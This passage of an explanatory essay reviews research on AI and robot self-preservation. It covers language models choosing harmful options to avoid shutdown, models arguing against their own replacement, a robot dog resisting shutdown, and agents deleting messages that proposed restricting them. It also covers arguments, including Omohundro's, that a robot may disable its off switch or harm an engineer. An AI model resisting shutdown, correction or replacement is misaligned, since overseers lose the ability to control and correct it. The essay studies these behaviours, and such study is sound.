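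The second experiment used 1,000 short dilemmas and 20 models. Each dilemma offered a lawful choice that would get the AI shut down and a harmful one that would save it. The models were told to give two answers, one to show to users and one based on "true inner thoughts" that nobody would see. GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9 percent of its public answers and 92.7 percent of its hidden ones.

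The gap between the public and hidden answers is alarming only if the hidden answer is the model's real one. Asking a model for the secret behind a respectable public answer is a strong cue to invent something sinister, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts. They also asked three smaller models for a single answer instead of a public and a hidden one. The table gives the share of harmful choices.

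| Model | Public answer | Hidden answer | Single answer | Single answer, task stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

The single-answer rates are the lowest in every row, so asking for two answers seems to have produced much of the harm, even in the answers meant for the public. The single-answer rates are not zero, though, and Qwen3-8B would still choose the harmful option in about 80 of every 1,000 dilemmas.

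For the last column, the researchers added a passage telling the model that its mission mattered most and that it would be a useless entity once it was off. This passage affected Qwen3-8B far more than one about the model's benefits to society, which raised its rate only to 14.6 percent. The model may have been protecting itself to finish its task, or it may have been role-playing, since the added passage resembles fiction about robots that refuse to die.

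Lu and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that was associated with self-preservation, and added or subtracted it as the model wrote. Adding it made harmful choices more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. This is better evidence than the hidden answers because it doesn't depend on the model's self-reports. But the direction could represent a self-preserving character as easily as the model's own preference, so the result doesn't rule out role-play.

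### One decision seen from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, checked whether models' advice changed with their assigned role, instead of asking the models about their preferences. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each of 23 models faced every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model advised against the replacement when it was the system in use, but in favor of it when it was the proposed replacement.

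A model that answered at random would score 25 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 percent, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40 percent. Biased models brought up switching costs that were not in the scenario when they were in the role of the system in use, but dismissed the same costs when they were in the role of the replacement.

Some caution about switching is reasonable when the improvement is small, so the researchers also asked models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. These judgments usually agreed more with the replacement's than with those of the system in use, so the bias came mainly from the model about to be replaced. In several models, the bias persisted even when the old system was known to produce unsafe code.

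This control rules out ordinary caution as an explanation, but not role-play. A model that learns it is the system in use may argue for itself the way a debater argues for an assigned side. The researchers could test this by assigning the model to advocate for another company's system. If it defended that system as stubbornly as it defended itself, the bias would come from playing the advocate.

The rate for one version of Qwen3-30B was 76.6 percent with the standard prompt. It fell to 48.3 percent when the prompt put the company's interests above the model's own, and to 32.1 percent when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. In a version trained to reason at length, the instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate from 33.2 to 3.2 percent. The first version's remaining 32.1 percent could reflect a preference or just poor attention to instructions.

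Migliarini and colleagues conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score may partly reflect too much deference. In about 24 percent of scenarios, the model argued against its own side in both roles. In a separate test with real benchmark scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including weaker ones. A robot that gave way to every challenger would be easy to replace, but a stranger could also easily persuade it to accept retirement.

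Scores also differ between successive models. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 percent, a third of its successor's rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and nobody can infer their scores from these figures.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for the unplugged fridge predicts a different response to a change in the test.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
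|---|---|---|
| Instructed goal | Remove the order to keep the robot running | The fridge stays plugged in |
| Role-play | Keep the facts but describe them as a dull maintenance log | The robot's choice changes with the style |
| Means to finish the task | Have a second robot take over the patrol | The fridge stays plugged in |
| Stable preference | Make all three changes at once | The robot still unplugs the fridge |

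The explanations can also combine, so a researcher would need to make the changes separately and together, many times. The experiments above each cover one or two rows. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a much larger attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its researchers built 11 test environments, switched 12 features on and off independently, and ran more than 600,000 trials on 23 models. They counted how often a model did something its operators would not have wanted, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it.

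Half of the features were strategic, meaning they would matter to an agent with goals of its own. These included monitoring by people and a threat to the model's continued operation. The other half included the date of the scenario and explicit instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of. Each group accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour, although the researchers note that a different choice of features would have given a different split.

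The most influential strategic features were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that its operators had different aims. Each raised the rate of unwanted behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. Threatening the model's operation had a smaller effect than either. This suggests that the main causes are instructed goals and unfinished tasks rather than an independent wish to survive, though it doesn't rule out a weak one. UK AISI also found some evidence that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict of goals.

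A well-chosen comparison can still fail if the test suggests the answer. In *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya advise researchers to write instructions with only one sensible reading, make the setting realistic, and avoid giving the model both a harmful action and a reason for it. The mention of unmonitored data in the accounting prompt went against the last recommendation. After building more than 20 test environments, Gerson and Aditya concluded that current models rarely show such behaviour consistently unless the setup is somewhat contrived.

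Contrived scenarios could also miss some forms of self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the two self-preservation studies it reviewed used sudden, obvious threats. Neither tested for subtler forms, such as a model concealing its capabilities or gathering resources long before anyone threatens it.

### From text to robots

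Almost all of this evidence comes from text, but in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown had eliminated resistance in Google DeepMind's software test, but they only reduced it in the simulated trials.

The results from these text simulations should carry over best to robots whose language model picks from a list of described tasks, as AutoRT's did, because that model receives much the same kind of input as the simulated agents. If designers write that the robot's main goal is to survive, they should expect some models to put that goal above a plainly worded ban on harming people.

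The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to robots. Even within the Sugarscape simulation, models gathered two to three times as much energy when Masumori and Ikegami gave them positions as coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. Switching from text to camera images would be a bigger change. Acting is also harder for a robot. A simulated agent kills its neighbour with one line of text, but the inspection robot would have to find the plug, grip it and pull.

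In the power-grid experiment, the prompt told the agents that the grid supplied hospitals. A robot in a real room would not be told that a fridge there holds vaccines. If its model doesn't recognise that the fridge's power cable keeps them cold, the robot may unplug it to recharge without any conflict between survival and ethics arising in the model. A text test would score that model as harmless. Finding the fault would require testing the robot with a low battery and a real fridge.

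## Whether a robot should have a stake in its own survival

Most designers protect a robot because it is expensive or has work to finish. Some neuroscientists and philosophers want to give robots a stake in their own survival. Damage would impair how such a robot senses, learns and moves, and survival would be one of its own aims rather than a service to its owner. Proponents expect this to make robots more adaptable and more considerate. Critics answer that robots will already have too much reason to survive, or that indifference to survival is one of a robot's advantages over a person.

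### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do. They ask whose goals a machine achieves. A robot that walks into a furnace on command achieves someone else's goal rather than its own. They say that in creatures with minds, feelings express the state of the body and guide behaviour. A machine that had to regulate itself might therefore acquire an equivalent of feeling, which would motivate it and help it evaluate its actions.

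On this view, the robot also has to be vulnerable. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a paper cut can't hurt a metal robot, but a robot with soft, sensor-filled skin could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start a repair. Man and Damasio suspect that such a robot would invent unprogrammed ways to protect itself, and that its thinking would improve as a result.

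The claim about feeling is hard to test, because a robot can compute a drive and act on it whether or not it feels anything. The claim about flexibility is easier to test, and Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) did so in *Need is All You Need*, using a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network decided whether to "ingest" the digit it was reading. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raised it. For example, if the rate was 0.005 and ingesting a 7 would raise it to 0.0055, the network trained one simulated copy of itself at each rate on recent images. It ingested the 7 if the copy with the higher rate did better.

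Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping labels, so that every image of a 0 might now count as a "nine". Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. Results were similar with small pictures of clothing.

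The ordinary network could not change its learning rate, and a higher rate helps when the labels keep changing. A fairer comparison would be with a network that chose its rate using the same simulations but did not have to wait for the right digit to change it. The researchers tested a network whose rate changed at random, but not this one, and they did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the rate. In their published pseudocode, an ingested digit also has whatever effect the network predicted, even if the network misread it, so a mistake does less harm than the idea of vulnerability suggests. The benefit probably came from the adjustable learning rate rather than from vulnerability.

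Sims (2022) argues for the same conclusion on philosophical grounds in *Self-Concern Across Scales*. He imagines an agent that recognises threatening dogs 99 percent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The agent seems to lack something basic, which Sims calls self-concern. He defines this as a system's tendency to return to states that let it keep maintaining itself. Self-concern doesn't require awareness of a self, and Sims attributes it to bacteria and plants.

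He lists three conditions that he thinks are necessary, but not sufficient, for self-concern in living things. The system must actively obtain energy and control how it uses it. The parts of its body that interact with its surroundings must carry information about both those surroundings and the system's own state. Its parts must also have a common fate, so that each depends on the others to keep going. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock partly meets the first condition but hardly meets the last, since its brush can wear out without affecting its battery.

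Sims considers the objection that a carefully planned suicide can be intelligent. He replies that intelligent behaviour of this kind only has to be capable of serving self-maintenance, not serve it every time. This saves the definition but makes it less demanding, because nearly any ability to plan could help an agent survive. Chess programs solve hard problems without any self-concern, so Sims has to say that they lack the sort of intelligence found in living things.

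### Seeing a need and sharing its cost

Man and Damasio acknowledge that stories about robots tend to end badly for the people who build them. As a safeguard, they propose empathy, an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others. In the later paper *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and performing feelings and has neglected being affected by them. They warn that this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and conclude that AI must itself be vulnerable and fully empathic.

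In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man separated the ability to see another's need from a share in its cost. They based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys that pass food to each other through a mesh. One agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is High or Low, and the simulation ends if either stays Low for ten steps in a row. The drive is about 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low. In some versions, the agent with food also carries half of its partner's drive:

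$$D=D_{\text{own}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the agent is High and its partner is Low. If the agent eats the food, it is certain to stay High. If it passes the food, it restores its partner but has a 10 percent chance of dropping to Low, which raises its own expected drive by 0.29. An agent that only sees its partner's need gains nothing from taking that risk. If the partner's need also adds to the agent's own drive, the partner's recovery lowers the agent's total drive by 1.47, so the agent does better to pass the food.

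Trained agents that could see their partner's energy but didn't share its drive let it starve, as did agents that could do neither. Those that shared the drive without seeing the energy passed food often and at the wrong times. Agents with both passed food when the partner needed it. Sharing the drive was also necessary for feeding the partner when the agent had to carry food along a row of squares, and when two mobile agents could feed each other in an open field.

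A real robot can't read another creature's needs directly, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers computed from its energy. The agent with food learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then used the same decoder to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on the row of squares.

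| What the agent had | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| A view of the partner's estimated need | 342 | 295 |
| A share of the partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the agents in the top row did essentially nothing to help it. The difference between 2,147 and 2,812 is less certain because the error ranges overlap. The decoder also works only because both agents express their energy in the same way. A robot that learned how its own low battery looks from outside would learn little about how a hungry person looks.

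These results suggest that sharing a partner's need does more to make an agent help than just seeing it, but they don't establish that a helper has to be vulnerable. Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's need into the agent's drive. An agent with no needs of its own could have had the same term, and it would presumably have passed the food every time. The agent that gives its partner's need half weight still puts itself first when both are Low, because eating lowers its total drive by 2.94 and passing lowers it by only 1.47. A designer who wanted a care robot to put a patient's equal need first would have to set the weight above 1.

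In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) think care could also develop without such a term. Over a long period, their agents would seek empowerment, the measure of control that Mantiuk and colleagues used. A vulnerable agent would have reason to protect other agents because they can enlarge or destroy its options. It might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

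The open-field simulation offers little support for this, but it was a weak test. Each agent had a 0.05 percent chance per step of an accident that only its partner could remedy. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future accidents together counted only about as much as 0.0005 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.05 of an immediate accident, so a selfish agent had little reason to keep its rescuer alive. Agents that depended more on each other might well help each other. But a robot has this reason to help only while it needs the other party, and a bedridden patient may have nothing to offer it.

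### A reason to survive that nobody put there

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, thinks that most capable agents will protect themselves even if their designers don't build in that drive. His paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) opens with a robot built to play chess, which has the same reason to avoid being switched off as Chin's chess program. His later essay *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer, and its goal of playing chess gives it no reason not to.

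Suppose the robot wins half its games and has time for 1,000 more, but has a 50 percent chance of being unplugged before it starts. If it does nothing, it can expect 250 wins. If it gives up 100 games to disable the switch, it can expect 450. Now suppose a designer adds a survival drive that makes staying on worth as much as 100 wins. Doing nothing is then worth 300 and disabling the switch 550, so the advantage of disabling it grows from 200 to 250.

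The drive matters more once the chess is over, because the original robot then gains nothing by resisting shutdown, while the robot with the drive still gains 50. An agent that protects itself only to finish a task should let people switch it off afterwards, as the language models did in Google DeepMind's test, but a standing drive gives it a reason to keep resisting.

There are exceptions to Omohundro's argument. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and an agent that destroys itself to make way for a more capable one with the same goal. More ordinary robots can be exceptions too, because the argument applies only if a robot can predict that a person will unplug it, can act to prevent that, and values future rewards enough to make the effort worthwhile. A can-collecting robot that heavily discounts future rewards will barely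 protect its battery, let alone try to stop its owner from unplugging it.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, says Omohundro's argument assumes systems whose goals always justify the means. That assumption can be challenged because a designer can include other goals or forbid some means outright. Muraven proposed competing goals as one way to prevent such single-mindedness. Omohundro's conclusion is safest read as a warning about capable agents with long-term goals and no effective limits on how they pursue them.

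Christov-Moore and his co-authors concede in the 2025 paper that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They also expect a vulnerable agent to be wary of any action it cannot undo.

Christov-Moore and colleagues want the agent to avoid terminal states above all, which they define as states from which it can never act again. Permanent shutdown is one such state, so an agent built to their design would probably be especially reluctant to let anyone switch it off for good, unless it also valued something that shutdown would protect. A temporary shutdown would be less of a problem if the agent trusted people to restart it.

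### Why a military robot might hold its fire

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that an armed robot doesn't need self-preservation as its main drive, "if at all", and he sees this as an ethical advantage. When the robot can't tell whether someone is a combatant, it can wait and risk its own destruction, which few people would ask of a soldier.

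Suppose a figure is approaching who is an attacker with probability p. Let L be the loss if an attacker gets through, and C the cost of killing an innocent person. Ignoring everything else, shooting has the lower expected cost only if

$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

A soldier who values their own life and a stranger's equally would shoot if the stranger were more than 50 percent likely to be an attacker. One who values their own life three times as much would shoot above 25 percent. If losing a robot matters one hundredth as much as killing an innocent person, the robot should hold fire until it is 99 percent sure that the stranger is an attacker.

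Arkin gives other reasons for expecting robots to do better than soldiers. They could have better sensors, and they need not act out of fear or anger. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly destroying their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. He doesn't expect robots to be perfect, and he lists serious unsolved problems, including how to tell combatants from civilians and how to assign responsibility for a robot's actions.

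The advantage shrinks when the robot is protecting someone. If it guards a tent with three soldiers inside, L includes their lives, and the threshold drops back to 25 percent. Omohundro's argument raises a similar difficulty, because even a robot without a survival drive has a reason to survive until it completes an important mission. If its program values the mission as much as an innocent life, the robot will shoot above the 50 percent threshold, just like the first soldier. For Arkin's argument to hold, designers must therefore limit what the mission can justify as well as leave out a survival drive.

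Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* lists the claim that robots need not protect themselves among the standard arguments for autonomous weapons. Some critics object to the killing itself, and a robot that waited longer before firing would not answer their objection. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviews the debate between Arkin and his critics and asks whether such weapons are wrong in themselves. He finds this case against them weaker than some critics have maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban.

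### Self-preservation without fear

In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Robert Fisher, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, says he thinks a robot should protect itself but not fear death. His vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its charger without any sign of panic. A robot with no drive to preserve itself would collide with things, overheat and never go for repairs. But an intense fear of death could push a robot to extremes. Fisher also points out that a robot can have backups, so it could lose its body and keep its mind.

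He proposes that a robot judge each action by a weighted sum:

$$\kappa_1\varphi_1+\kappa_2\varphi_2+\kappa_3\varphi_3$$

Here φ₁ covers the health of everyone the action affects, φ₂ their wider well-being, including their property, and φ₃ the robot's own mind. Fisher calls these terms costs and asks the robot not to decrease their total. Taken literally, that would rule out helping people, so he evidently means that the total benefit must not fall. He chose this over a duty to increase the benefit because he wants robots to be free to do as they like when nobody is affected, and doesn't want them to force too much help on people.

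Suppose a vandal is dragging a robot towards a canal. The robot can pull free and bruise him, which lowers the health term by 0.5, or it can go into the water and have its mind destroyed, which lowers the mind term by 20. With weights of 10 on health and 1 on the mind, and ignoring the price of the body, pulling free scores −5 and going into the water scores −20. Both lower the total, so Fisher's rule allows neither. A designer would have to add that the robot should then choose the smaller loss, in which case it would pull free. If the robot had a backup from an hour earlier, going into the water would lower the mind term by only 0.1, and it would not resist.

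The backup makes the robot gentler without changing its values, which is a good reason to make one. But how well it protects people depends on how much weight the robot gives each of its drives. Fisher accepts that any limits on self-preservation may be "soft" and that a robot might not always put a person before itself. He worries most about the early years, when intelligent machines would be few and vulnerable and might reason that they had to make people powerless to be safe. That reasoning doesn't involve a fear of death, so removing the fear would not prevent it.

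### Exploring without being curious

The AI researcher Nate Soares applies similar reasoning to curiosity. *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes between curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake, the evolved drive, and the behaviour it produces, such as investigating a surprise until it makes sense. A capable agent needs the behaviour, but Soares sees no reason to assume it will have the drive or value the enjoyment. He thinks the same about survival. An agent sent to fetch coffee can reject any plan in which a truck hits it, simply because it would then fail to deliver the coffee.

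Suppose the inspection robot estimates a 20 percent chance that an unexplored corridor is a shortcut that would save it 30 minutes over the coming month. Exploring the corridor takes 4 minutes and saves an expected 6, so the robot goes in. If the building is about to close and the shortcut could save only 5 minutes, the expected saving is 1 minute and the robot stays out. A robot with a curiosity reward might go in in both cases.

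The robot must already know a good deal about corridors to make this calculation. One commenter on Soares's post asked how an agent would learn that much without a curiosity reward, which helps it improve through free play before it can plan well. This is a strong objection for robots that start out knowing little, but a weaker one for robots that learn from human data or from other robots. Another commenter suggested that in a fleet that pools its experience, each robot could follow one hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the rest would learn from the result. This would remove the need for individual curiosity, but exploring a stairwell this way would be expensive and would endanger anyone at the bottom.

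### Tying a robot's needs to what people want

Baldassarre and colleagues propose keeping a robot's drives but connecting them to people's aims. In their framework, a purpose is what a designer or user wants, and a desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose. A desire is called a need if the designer builds it in and a mission if the robot learns it. A goal is a specific state that would satisfy the desire in a particular place. For example, if the desire is "fruit sorted into containers", the goal might be apples in a basket in one kitchen and pears in a bowl in another.

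An imaginary robot illustrates the framework. It moves between two places, each with a person and a charger. Before anyone gives it a job, it has needs for company and energy. Being beside a smiling person gives it a reward of 1. Reaching a charger gives it a reward of 1 minus its battery level, so at 30 percent charge the reward is 0.7. As it explores, the robot stores each rewarding state as a goal. It then looks for patterns and finds that visiting people is rewarding during the day but not at night, when they are asleep, and that charging is rewarding only when the battery is low.

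The user now gives the robot the purpose of visiting people in the daytime. The robot forms a mission worth 1 for each such visit, in addition to the 1 for company. It still calls on sleeping people, because there is no penalty for doing so. The user therefore adds a purpose of recharging at night, worth up to 1, and a ban on night visits with a penalty of 10. A robot that recharges and also disturbs someone at night can now score −9 on its missions. Recharging during the day still carries no penalty, and the user might add one later.

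Under this arrangement, the robot may neglect its own need for energy. A daytime visit gives a reward of 2, while charging gives at most 1, even with an empty battery. A robot that always chose the larger immediate reward could keep visiting people until its battery ran out. Baldassarre and colleagues allow priorities to change with circumstances, so a designer could give energy more weight as the battery drains. They also allow a strict ranking with safety and ethics at the top.

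A ranking would be better for shutdown, which their example doesn't cover. Suppose the user adds a penalty of 10 for resisting the off switch. A robot that expects 20 more daytime visits would lose 40 if switched off, so it would resist despite the penalty. If accepting shutdown ranked above every mission, the robot would not resist, however many visits it expected.

The framework depends on the robot learning the right mission, and Baldassarre and colleagues leave open how it would do so. Even if the user and the robot share a language, "visit" could mean a wave from the doorway or an hour of conversation. Baldassarre and colleagues designed the framework to ensure that all the robot's goals come from people, so Man and Damasio would not regard those goals as the robot's own.

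### Disputes that evidence could settle, and others

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether vulnerability makes a learner more flexible by comparing Man's network with one that adjusts its learning rate freely. They could test whether vulnerability produces care by making two agents depend heavily on each other, without writing either one's needs into the other's drive, and then removing the dependence. If the agents then stopped helping each other, they had helped only because each needed the other.

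Researchers could also test how a survival drive affects a robot's response to shutdown. They could build two robots that differ only in the drive and switch each off, sometimes during a task and sometimes after it. If Omohundro is right, both will resist during the task if they are capable enough, and only the robot with the drive will resist afterwards. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right about shared priorities, a vulnerable robot that also shares people's needs should accept shutdown sooner than either. Arkin's case depends instead on whether robots can learn to recognise civilians reliably in the confusion of a battle.

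Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. If Arkin showed that robots kill fewer civilians, someone who shares Sparrow's concern could still hold that a machine should not decide to kill. Man and Damasio want to build machines that care about what they do, partly to study feeling and consciousness, but an owner who only wants clean floors may prefer a vacuum cleaner that doesn't care about anything.

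People may also disagree about what they would owe a robot with a stake in its own survival. Sims asks whether the robot's concern for itself would oblige people not to interfere with it, even if it were not conscious. Fisher is unsure whether it would be right to turn off machines with motives like ours. A robot's owner will eventually want to replace it, so anyone who thinks such a robot would have a claim to go on existing has a reason to hesitate before building even a safe one.
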